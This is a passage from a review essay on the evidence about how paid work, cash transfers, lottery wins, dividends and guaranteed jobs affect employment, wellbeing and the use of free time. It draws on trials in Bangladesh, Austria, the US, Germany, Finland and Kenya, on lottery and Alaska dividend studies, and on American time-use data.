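The main outcome was an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and sense of control. Work raised it by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. The severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, nearly as large as the gap between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where wanting to please the interviewer would not have helped them. But life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups, so measuring it alone would have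 missed most of the difference between work and cash.

When the eight weeks ended, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week at various wages, including nothing. About 70% were willing to work for nothing (66% in the abstract of the version that Hussam and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review*). About 55% would do so even if it meant giving up 200 taka they could earn by answering a brief survey, a sum about equal to the average participant's savings. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it. This is stronger evidence than Jacobs's survey, because these people were turning down real money. But the choice covered only one week, and some may have hoped that the charity would offer them jobs later.

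The results support some parts of Jahoda's theory better than others. The work itself seems to have mattered, since people felt worse the more days had passed since their last shift. Workers randomly chosen to receive a calendar of all their shifts in advance did no better than those who learned their shifts week by week. Most of the extra socialising happened on days off. People who had been most idle before the study gained no more than anyone else, which counts against boredom as the main problem.

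The clearest change was in how participants saw their standing in the family, which they rated by comparing themselves with the relative they most respected. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher with either. The men's answers fit Tomasi's claim that people take a pride in providing for their family that a state payment cannot give them. However, most features of the job were not randomised, so the trial could not show which ones caused the benefit.

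### The same task without pay

If Danaher is right that people can find the goods of work in unpaid activity, the neighbourhood survey might have helped people even without a wage. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2024), in *The Household at Work*, tested this with 2,513 married couples in the same camps. They chose the husband or the wife at random and assigned each couple to paid work, an equal amount of cash, the same work unpaid, or only a small survey fee. The trial lasted six weeks, and the full payment was 1,200 taka ($12) a week.

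Paid work raised wellbeing by 0.11 standard deviations for men and 0.08 for women. Unpaid work raised it by a negligible 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women, and cash had a similarly small effect on men. For women, the 2024 draft puts the gain from cash at half the gain from paid work, but *The favourable impact of livelihood opportunities for vulnerable Rohingya refugees* (Lane and Kelley, 2024) puts it at a quarter.

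The evidence that activity helps people only when someone pays for it is weaker than it looks. The effects of cash and unpaid work add up to about half the effect of paid work, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the sum equals the full effect (p = 0.28). The unpaid workers were also very poor and did a task researchers had chosen for them, so their position was very different from that of a retired teacher with a pension who volunteers at a library she loves.

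It is also unclear why most workers in the first experiment were willing to continue without pay when unpaid workers in the second gained nothing. This may be because the first group had already spent eight weeks as paid employees, so an extra week prolonged a role that they and their families already valued, which the unpaid workers never had.

*Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2026) analyses the paid-work and control couples from the same trial in more detail. The workers' gains were about half those in the first experiment, although the weekly pay was more than twice as high. The wives of men with jobs gained almost as much as their husbands and reported a stronger sense of purpose, even though their own days hardly changed. Husbands gained nothing when their wives worked. In these families, a job seems to help partly by letting both spouses live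 as they think a husband and wife should.

Those views could change. Fifteen months later, the researchers offered each couple a single one-week job and asked each partner privately who should take it. About half of the men whose wives had worked in the trial wanted their wife to have it, compared with about a quarter of the men who had worked themselves. Some couples may have thought the experienced partner should do it again, but husbands whose wives had worked also saw fewer drawbacks in women's employment generally. Six weeks of their wives working had apparently changed what these men expected, in a conservative community where almost none of the women had previously had a paid job.

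### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The Austrian trial tested paid work in a rich country with a welfare state. In Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. The guarantee ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

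Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. They earned at least the minimum wage in their occupation's collective agreement, around €1,500 a month. They could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one after the training refused.

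Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of people with similar ages, health, education and work histories. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started first, and the other started four months later. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first group had jobs and the second was just beginning its training. The first group's average income was €1,280 a month, €392 more than the second group's. The table below gives other differences on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column is the probability of seeing a gain at least that large if the programme had no effect.

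| Outcome | Gain from starting first | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the benefits of work | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 0.029 |
| Overall wellbeing | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| Social inclusion | 0.24 | 0.083 |
| Physical health | 0.07 | 0.119 |
| Time structure | 0.05 | 0.173 |
| Fewer symptoms of depression | 0.05 | 0.311 |

The clearest improvements were in money and recognition. Time structure, which Jahoda had thought very important, improved only slightly. Only about 43 people answered these questions, so the trial could easily have missed moderate effects on health, routine or inclusion, and its positive findings are less secure. The significance tests looked only for gains, and the result for overall wellbeing would miss the usual 5% threshold if the test also allowed for harm. However, members of the first group had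 jobs on only about half the days since the programme began, so the effect of having a job may be roughly twice that shown.

The second group was an imperfect control because its members knew they would soon get jobs, and got them within months. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed 71 similar unemployed people in three other towns. A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher than these people on both the benefits of work and social status. This comparison covers a longer period but is less reliable, because only about a third of the people the researchers approached in the other towns responded, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

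Before any of its members had started a guaranteed job, the second group rated their social status higher than people in other towns rated theirs. Their income had not changed, but they were in training and expected to be employed soon. This resembles the improvement among unemployed Germans who reached pension age. In both cases people felt better about their position once they had a respectable way to describe what they did, or soon would do.

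The gain in recognition is also some evidence against Cordasco and Véliz's prediction that people would take little pride in a job they owed to a government rule. It is only a partial test, because these jobs met real local needs and no machine was available to do them. A woman who repairs chairs her neighbours want may feel quite differently about her work from one whose employer keeps her only because the law forbids replacing her with a machine.

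To measure the effect on the whole municipality, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of other towns, choosing the weights so that past unemployment matched. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to the comparison, but around three in ten of the other towns did at least as well without a job guarantee, so this fall may be due to chance. Public spending per participant was €1,092 a month, 28% more than for similar unemployed people elsewhere. The difference was not larger partly because wages replaced benefits the state would have paid anyway.

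Longer follow-ups of American youth programmes show that early results can overstate or understate lasting effects. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) found that a randomly assigned place in residential job training raised participants' earnings by about 12% in the fourth year, but much of the gain later faded. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer and colleagues, 2024) found that men who served longer in the Civilian Conservation Corps of the 1930s had no early improvement in jobs or wages, but lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes. But length of service was not randomly assigned.

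### Three years of cash in the United States and Germany

The cash trials instead gave people money and let them decide how much to work. From 2020 to 2023, OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, according to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), a summary for a network that promotes basic income. Over a year, that comes to eight or nine working days. More than half of recipients' extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

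In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that recipients increased their leisure more than any other use of their time. Recipients did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in education overall, although younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients' income excluding the payments fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the control group, but with the payments they were almost $10,000 a year better off.

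*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) found large reductions in stress and hunger in the first year, but these faded. By the second year, recipients' mental health was no better than the control group's, and their physical health never improved. People may have grown used to the extra income. Inflation also reduced what $1,000 could buy by about 15% over the three years, but that is too little to explain why the benefits disappeared.

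Marinescu cites the trial as a reason to doubt that replacing people's incomes would replace the happiness they get from jobs. The trial supports this doubt only indirectly, because most recipients had a job, so it mainly measured the effect of adding money to wages. A displaced worker who receives the same payment instead of a wage might benefit much more, because without it he could lose his home.

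The results of the German trial, published in April 2025, were more positive. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen, working with academic researchers, gave 122 people €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with about 1,580 others. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and started with a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives, had better mental health, saved more and spent more time with other people.

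The German trial was too small to establish that its result on hours contradicts the American one. If working hours in a group like this have a standard deviation of 12 a week, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is more than two hours either way, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction of 1.3 hours. The participants also differed, since the Germans had no partner and, in most cases, no children to look after. A single man of 30 with a full-time job has less reason to cut his hours than a mother who is paying for childcare.

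The difference in wellbeing is harder to explain, because Germans already had public health insurance and a stronger safety net, which might suggest a smaller benefit from the cash. The German participants were less poor than the Americans, so they could save much of the payment, and the security of having savings may have lasted longer than the relief of paying overdue bills. Neither trial can test this explanation directly.

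### Finland's payment without conditions

Finland's trial changed the conditions on benefits more than the amount. In 2017 and 2018, the country's social insurance agency paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic unemployment benefit would have been. They no longer had to look for work to get the money, and they could keep it if they found a job. The agency picked them at random from people already on benefits and made participation compulsory, which avoided the bias that can arise when people volunteer.

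*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no clear effect on employment in the first year of the basic income. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group. But the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected more of the control group, so the researchers could not tell how much of the small gain came from the basic income.

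In a survey near the end of the trial, recipients rated their lives 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group, and reported less stress. Since most of them had little more money than before, the difference suggests that unconditional payments felt better than benefits with duties attached. That would fit the German pension results. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and nobody had measured wellbeing beforehand. If contented recipients were more willing to respond, the true difference could be smaller.

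### Whole villages in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly runs the longest trial, in rural western Kenya. It began in 2018 and covers 295 villages. In 44 villages, every adult receives about $0.75 a day for twelve years. In another 80, every adult received the same amount for two years, and in 71, each adult received a single payment of about $500. The remaining 100 villages are the control group. This is the closest of the cash trials to a basic income because whole villages receive the money.

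*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that after about two years, recipients worked roughly as much as people in the control villages, but did less wage work and more work in their own businesses. New shops and other small enterprises opened, and existing ones earned more. An earlier telephone survey during the COVID-19 pandemic found modest reductions in hunger, illness and depression.

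Someone who owns no bicycle, sewing machine or stock to sell can use cash to buy these and earn more. That explains why free money did not reduce work in these villages, but it makes the result a poor guide to a rich society in which machines supply most goods. An office worker whose job has disappeared may have no opportunity comparable to a Kenyan farmer's chance to open a kiosk, however much cash she has.

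### The American negative income tax

The largest estimated reductions in work come from four experiments that the US government funded between 1968 and 1982, covering more than 8,000 families. They tested a negative income tax, which pays a family without earnings a guaranteed amount and withdraws part of it as earnings rise:

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

Suppose the guarantee is $1,000 a month and the withdrawal rate is 50%. A family that earns $800 receives $600 and has $1,400 in total. If it earns another $100, the payment falls by $50, so its total income rises by only $50. The scheme gives people two reasons to work less. They have more income to begin with, and an extra hour of work adds less to it. OpenResearch's payments had only the first effect, since recipients kept the full $1,000 whatever they earned.

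*A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Robins, 1985) found that husbands cut their hours by about 5%, single mothers by 13% and wives by 21%. The percentage for wives is so high partly because they worked fewer paid hours to begin with. Wives cut about 117 hours a year and husbands 89. Families could also increase their payments by hiding earnings, so some of the apparent reduction in work was probably work they didn't report.

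In *Income and Psychological Distress* (1979), Thoits and Hannan found no general improvement in mental health in the Seattle and Denver experiment, and distress rose in some groups. Changes in the family may have contributed to these results. Researchers first reported that the payments led more couples to separate, which alarmed politicians and helped to end interest in the policy. Later researchers disputed this finding.

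### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials arises because their control groups had different alternatives. In the refugee camp, the control group had almost nothing to do and no legal way to find a job, so even a small clerical task could make a large difference. In Finland, the control group had similar incomes to the recipients but had to satisfy officials to keep them. Most people in OpenResearch's control group could find jobs and did. The same payment might therefore help much more in one of these places than in another.

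The refugees also had fewer uses for the money than Kenyan villagers, who could invest it, or American recipients, who could buy a little free time. In the couples trial, households with a paid worker saved more and reduced their debts but did not consume more. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to fear that aid agencies would cut rations. If couples in the cash group were equally cautious, their daily lives would hardly have changed, which could help explain why their wellbeing barely rose.

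Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as a basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". The refugee trials support this conclusion best, because only they gave work and cash to people who otherwise had neither. In the Finnish survey, unemployed people seemed to feel better when the state stopped requiring them to look for work, so ending such requirements may also help. The German trial shows that money can improve the lives of people whose jobs already provide company and routine. None of the cash trials measured how people with a good income and no prospect of a job feel after several years.

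The recipients' existing interests also matter. Ireland's randomised payment went to artists, who already knew what they would do with more free time. Most other trials selected people by income or employment status, and there is no particular reason to expect those participants to have had an unpaid project in mind.

### From a few recipients to everyone

People who know that a payment will stop have good reason to keep their jobs. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000. If a recipient invested all of it and earned 3% a year above inflation, she could draw about $90 a month forever. At the same return, a permanent payment of $1,000 a month would be worth about $400,000. A 58-year-old could retire early on the permanent payment, but the three-year payment would barely change her plans.

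Two experiments varied how long payments would last, and people who were promised payments for longer changed their behaviour more. After two years in Kenya, villagers who expected ten more years of payments had expanded their businesses more than those whose payments were ending, although both groups had received the same amount so far. In Seattle and Denver, husbands with a five-year guarantee cut their working hours more than those with a three-year guarantee. Both results suggest that short trials underestimate the effects of a permanent income.

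A short trial can also exaggerate how much payments reduce work. A mother who wants six months at home with her baby, or a cook who wants to take a course, may do it while the payments last and then return to work. Under a permanent scheme they would have no reason to hurry. The problem is worse for a temporary negative income tax, because people keep less of what they earn from an hour of work during the trial than they will afterwards. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the time limit just by multiplying their results by a fixed factor.

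Other effects appear only when everyone receives the money. When only a few recipients cut their hours, employers do not have to raise wages, and outside donors or a national budget can fund the payments without a noticeable tax increase. A universal payment would probably need higher taxes, which could discourage work much as the negative income tax did. Social habits might also change. If one recipient stops working on Fridays, most of her friends are still at work, but if thousands of people in her town did the same, they could spend the day together playing football or having long lunches, and more people might want Fridays off.

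The Kenyan trial captures some of these effects because it paid everyone in a village. But the money came from foreign donors, and people in the surrounding region still had to earn a living. Expectations about work can shift within months, as the Rohingya husbands' attitudes did.

The trials are fairly good evidence that a modest basic income would not make most people in today's economies leave their jobs within a few years. They are much weaker evidence of what people would do over a lifetime. They are weakest as evidence of what people would do in a society without jobs, because most recipients could go back to work when the payments ended. Lottery winners and people who receive permanent dividends at least know that they will keep the money.

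## Lottery winners, dividends and guaranteed public jobs

Lotteries give some people far more money than any research budget could, and the winners keep it for good. Lotteries also make a good natural experiment, because among people with the same number of tickets in the same draw, winning depends only on luck. Comparing winners with everyone else would be misleading, since people who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways.

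Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* by comparing Swedish players who had the same chance of a large prize. One comparison group is 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990, in a savings scheme that held monthly draws instead of paying interest. Fixed prizes ranged from 1,000 to 2 million kronor and did not depend on how much someone had saved. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s, so the winners were not just keen gamblers.

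*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the US tax records of 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000 in a lottery. It compared these winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings had moved in parallel until the first group won.

### How much less winners work

Most of the American prizes were modest. The median was worth $44,000 after tax, or about $1,900 a year for the rest of the winner's life, counting half of a married winner's prize as the spouse's. For every $100 won, winners earned about $2.30 a year less over the next five years. Every $100,000 won reduced the share of winners with a job by 3.7 percentage points. Income from self-employment fell too, so winners were generally not leaving their jobs to start businesses.

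Swedish winners reacted about half as strongly. For more than ten years, they earned about $1.10 a year less for every $100 won. A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) cut the average working week by 1.3 hours and the share of people in work by 2 percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, so most who cut back worked less in the same job. The Swedish pension system steers most people to retire at 65, which may be one reason the response was smaller than in America.

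Golosov and colleagues also converted each prize into a yearly income. An extra dollar a year led people to earn about 50 cents less. Since they paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, they had 60 cents more to spend. If people responded to a basic income the same way, $1,000 a month for life would reduce the average adult's earnings by about $6,000 a year, or roughly a sixth. That is four times the fall in the OpenResearch trial, which paid the same monthly amount for three years. The time limit probably explains some of the difference. OpenResearch's recipients were also poor, and the poorest quarter of lottery winners used most of their extra income to buy more rather than work less.

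An older and much-cited estimate is far lower. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, found that Massachusetts winners in the 1980s gave up only about 11 cents of earnings for each extra dollar. Their prizes averaged $1.1 million, and large prizes can make the response look smaller because winners cannot cut their earnings below zero. A cleaner on $30,000 a year who wins $5 million and never works again would seem almost indifferent to money on this measure, because her earnings fall by only 60 cents a year per $100 won.

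### Why most winners still have a job

In the surveys that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. One of these surveys, *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* by Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, covered 117 winners in Ohio and Iowa whose prizes averaged $3.63 million. Of these winners, 85.5% had kept working, most of them full time for the same employer. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million called the prize "just a bonus that came my way".

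The surveys and the tax records are compatible, because winners can cut their hours without quitting. Suppose ten colleagues on equal pay all win a prize, and one quits while two others drop from five days a week to four. Nine out of ten still have a job, but the group earns 14% less. In a survey of Swedish winners, *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009), fewer than 12% quit, but about 24% took unpaid full-time leave and 16% shortened their hours. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (2015) found that Dutch winners also cut their hours but rarely left the labour force.

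Prize size explains much of the remaining variation in whether winners quit. In the Ohio and Iowa survey, people who kept working had won an average of $2.59 million, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for those who quit. Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, so the true share who quit could be quite different.

The 43 biggest winners in Massachusetts are more informative about life when work is optional, because their prizes paid an average of $160,000 a year for twenty years, about nine times their previous earnings. In the year before they won, 70% of them had earnings, but only 33% did six years afterwards. Among people who had won trivial sums, the share fell from 69% to 57%, so the large prizes seem to have reduced the share working by about 25 percentage points. The group is tiny and its average age was 50, so younger winners might have kept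 working. Still, the finding that most winners keep working comes mainly from people who could not afford to stop for good, or who won a few million dollars and liked their jobs.

Arvey and colleagues found that lottery winners who considered work central to their lives were less likely to quit, especially if they had won a great deal. This fits Scripter's view that an occupation can become part of a person in a way that money does not replace. But the researchers measured these attitudes after the win, sometimes many years later, and people who had quit may have come to consider work less important.

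### Lasting satisfaction, uncertain happiness

In 2016 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. More than a decade after their win, large-prize winners were still more satisfied with their lives than players who had won little or nothing, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. They also rated themselves slightly happier, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. They were more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health, friends or family.

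The money had no clear effect on the survey's measure of mental health. According to a column in the NZ Herald, related work by the same researchers found that doctors prescribed winners fewer drugs for mental health problems. Physical health did not improve noticeably. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, from the same project, found no significant link between prize size and long-term health, and little sign that winners often squander their money.

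The Swedish lottery winners' gain in life satisfaction lasted much longer than the drop in stress among OpenResearch's recipients, which had disappeared by the second year. The Swedish winners usually still had a good part of their prize ten years later, while the American recipients knew when their payments would end. Financial security may therefore matter as much as the amount of money received.

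People's circumstances seem to affect how they judge their lives more than how they feel, as Knabe and colleagues found among unemployed Germans. But the researchers in the Swedish study asked a general question about happiness and did not record mood during the day. They asked about feeling important only as one part of the mental health index, so improvements elsewhere in the index could have hidden any drop in how useful winners felt after cutting their hours.

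### Dividends for a whole community

Unlike a lottery prize, which makes one person richer, Alaska's yearly dividend goes to nearly all residents, including children. The state has paid it since 1982 from an investment fund built on oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 per person. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

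The American lottery estimates suggest that a $1,500 dividend would cut an adult's earnings by roughly $750 a year, which would be hard to detect in figures for a whole state. Jones and Marinescu offer another explanation, that Alaskans spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people and offset the hours that others give up. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the world, as this explanation predicts. The explanation is less reassuring for a highly automated economy, where machines might do all the extra work that more customers create.

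The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, began paying its members a share of casino profits in 1996. Every adult received the same amount, about $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked. Researchers had by chance been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them Cherokee, so they could compare families that received the money with neighbours who did not. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Randall Akee, William Copeland and colleagues found no sign that parents worked less.

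They did find large effects on the poorest children. An extra $4,000 a year for the household led to about one more year of schooling by age 21, and cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. Akee and colleagues think better parenting was a likely reason. In *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (2003), Jane Costello and colleagues found that children whose families rose out of poverty became less aggressive and defiant, until they were no worse than children who had never been poor. Their anxiety and depression did not change.

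The casino also brought jobs, which may have helped some of the same families. Children could collect their own share at 18 if they finished high school but only at 21 if they did not, which gave them a good reason to stay in school. Even so, the results suggest that a permanent income may matter most for people too young to have a job, an effect that studies of adults' working hours do not measure.

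### Public jobs for Gulf citizens

The oil-rich Gulf monarchies have shared their income with citizens largely by employing them. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. These jobs were secure, with higher pay and a lighter workload than private firms offered.

Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees, but this does not show that the work itself makes them content. They may be happier because they earn more for doing less, or because people who obtain government posts had better schooling or family connections to begin with. The comparison also includes Arab countries outside the Gulf.

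It also provides little evidence on whether light work supplies the goods that Gheaus and Herzog describe. A clerk with two hours of real tasks a day has colleagues, a title and somewhere to be in the morning, but he may have little chance to become excellent at anything and may suspect that nobody would notice if he stayed at home. The guaranteed jobs in Marienthal differed in this respect, because residents repaired furniture and helped elderly neighbours.

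Good public jobs also made other jobs less attractive. Many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed until a government post came up, so part of the region's high youth unemployment was voluntary. A job guarantee that paid far more than the alternatives could lead people elsewhere to wait in the same way, unless it gave a post to everyone who asked.

Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $50 by January 2015. Governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many would not accept the wages on offer or lacked the skills. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' bonuses and allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later. Several states reduced subsidies on necessities, and when people objected, the authorities often restricted public debate further and increased repression.

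Saudi citizens did adapt to some extent. Their official unemployment rate fell from nearly 13% at the end of 2017 to 7% at the end of 2024, as many more of them, especially women, took private-sector jobs. The government had also required firms to hire citizens, so this was hardly a spontaneous change in attitudes to private employment.

### Who else gets the money, and who can stop it

| Group | How long it lasts | Do neighbours get it? | Who can stop it |
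|---|---|---|---|
| Large lottery winners | For life, if they manage it well | No | Nobody, once they have the cash |
| Alaskans | No end date, but the amount varies | Yes | State politicians |
| Eastern Cherokee | As long as the casino makes money | Other members do | The tribe's government, or a drop in gamblers |
| Gulf public employees | A career, if the oil revenue holds up | Many other citizens have similar jobs | The government |

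Only the lottery winners own their money outright. Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, when the state was short of revenue, though Alaskans could vote him out. Gulf citizens have much less say over their rulers, and Chan and colleagues treat their position as a warning about depending on a single provider. If machines produced most goods and a government handed out the proceeds, ordinary people would be in a similar position to Gulf citizens, unless they also had property or a vote that counted.

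Lottery evidence is limited because everyone around the winners still has to work. Even winners' spouses cut back much less than the winners did, and counting them raised the Swedish estimate of the fall in work by only 23%. Couples who retire together tend to be happier with the change than couples who retire at different times, so people may value free time more when others have it too. If so, lottery studies underestimate how much a whole society would cut its hours, and perhaps how much it would enjoy doing so.

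Gulf citizens share their good fortune with one another, but they live among migrants who work very hard. These migrants make up most of the private workforce, and they build the towers, drive the taxis and look after the children. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Several states have loosened the rules, but very few migrants can ever become citizens. A citizen with an undemanding desk job therefore ranks above most of the people he meets in a day, and some of his satisfaction may come from that. If machines did the migrants' work, he would no longer have them to rank above.

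## Time diaries of people with more free hours

Tax records show how much less lottery winners work, but not what they do with the time. Researchers study that with time diaries, in which people account for everything they did over a whole day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over during 2025 and asked each of them about the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Because the activities have to add up to 24 hours, people have less room to exaggerate than when asked how long they usually work.

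Time diaries that cover one day per person can be used to estimate a group's average, but not to describe individuals. On an average day in 2025, 5.3% of Americans volunteered, for about 2.2 hours each, or 7 minutes a day across the whole population. The diaries would look the same whether one person in twenty volunteered every day or everybody volunteered one day in twenty.

Interviewers also record only the main activity, except when someone is minding a child. If someone watches videos on a phone while cooking, interviewers record only the cooking, so the diaries understate screen use.

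Diaries also do not measure how good the time was. Ramey and Francis (2009) reproduce a 1985 survey in which Americans rated their enjoyment of activities out of 10. Television scored 7.8, above people's jobs (7.0) but below visiting friends (8.2), going to church (8.5) and playing with children (8.8). The ratings are forty years old and do not cover purpose, but they suggest that someone who swaps a job for television may enjoy the day more while missing activities they would enjoy more still.

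### Shorter weeks and longer retirements

People with jobs still work far more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted. Ramey and Francis estimate that the average American worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to under 38 in 2005. Little of this became leisure. Hours of work per person of working age fell by only five or six, mainly because many more women took jobs, and young people mostly replaced work with school. Americans aged 25 to 54 gained about five hours of leisure a week by 1980 but had lost them again by 2005. Those aged 65 and over gained 14 hours.

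Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week looks less mistaken when working hours are averaged over everyone. Americans aged 15 and over, including students and pensioners, worked an average of 3.03 hours a day in 2025, or about 21 hours a week. Crafts (2021) found in *The 15-Hour Week* that expected lifetime hours of leisure and unpaid work in Britain rose by 60% between 1931 and 2011. According to the research institute AIER, British workers around 1930 had about 65.5 of their 112 waking hours a week free of paid work. A fifteen-hour week would have left them 97 free hours, an increase of 48%.

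Britons gained more free time than Keynes forecast, but much of it came as retirement. Free time in retirement is little help to a parent who wants to be home by four o'clock, and someone who dies at 66 gets hardly any of it. Crafts adds that people cannot work as little during their careers as Keynes expected, partly because they have to save for a long retirement.

Leisure has also grown unevenly since the 1960s. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2008) found that American men gained five hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003–05 and women gained three, almost all of it before 1985. After 1985, men who had not finished high school gained another eight hours a week, while male college graduates lost six.

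Unemployment and disability explain less than half of this widening gap. Among men without jobs, the less educated had ten more hours of leisure a week than the more educated, who did more housework, childcare, job search and civic activity. Among full-time workers in 2025, the best-paid quarter had 3.7 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.2 for the lowest-paid quarter.

### A day with and without a job

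The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published tables do not separate retired people from the unemployed or the ill. People aged 75 and over are the closest group to retirees, since they average only 16 minutes of work a day. The table gives minutes per day in 2025. The first three columns cover adults, except for the games figures. Those include everyone aged 15 and over, including parents, whether or not they have a job.

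| Activity | Employed, no children at home | No job, no children at home | No job, children at home | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, including travel | 326 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Sleep | 530 | 562 | 559 | not published |
| Television | 133 | 254 | 138 | 266 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 32 | 46 | not published | 29 |
| Socialising | 31 | 40 | 43 | 34 |
| Housework, cooking and gardening | 97 | 158 | 185 | 164 |
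| Caring for and helping others | 13 | 20 | 134 | 14 |
| Education | 13 | 17 | 31 | not published |
| Volunteering, civic and religious activity | 11 | 23 | 21 | 25 |

Adults with no job and no children at home do 5.3 fewer hours of paid work a day than their employed counterparts. They spend 38% of that time watching television, 19% on chores and 10% sleeping. Care, education, and civic and religious life together take up about 7%. They volunteer for an average of 10 minutes a day, compared with 4 minutes for those with jobs.

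Among parents, by contrast, chores and care account for 43% of the gap in working hours between those without jobs and those with them, and television for only 13%. People whose families need them seem to have less trouble finding something to do, although many of these parents gave up their jobs to look after their children. Women also do much more of this work than men. Mothers without jobs watch two hours of television a day, and fathers without jobs watch more than three.

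These comparisons are between different people, and adults without jobs are older on average. The recession that began in 2007 is a better test because many people lost hours they would otherwise have worked. In *Time use during the great recession*, Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found that about 30% of the lost hours went to housework and other home production, and about 50% to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Job search took between 2% and 6%. In an earlier draft, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Did Time Use Change in the Recession* (2012), childcare took around 6%, and people's own health care, education and civic activities took around 12%. That is a larger share for useful activities than in the 2025 comparison, partly because it includes visits to the doctor.

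In *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment*, Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller tracked unemployed people in New Jersey as they started new jobs. Their time spent on home production dropped sharply, as comparisons between employed and unemployed people would predict. Their leisure time dropped less than such comparisons would suggest, partly because they had been busy looking for a job just beforehand.

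Retired people, unlike the unemployed, are not looking for work, but television still takes up most of their extra leisure. In 2005, Americans aged 65 and over without jobs had 2.4 more hours of leisure a day than those with jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Leisure time and older Americans* (2007). They spent 1.3 of those extra hours on television and half an hour on reading. Most retired people are nevertheless satisfied with their lives, so watching four hours of television a day does not necessarily mean that something is wrong.

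### Working-age men who are not looking for a job

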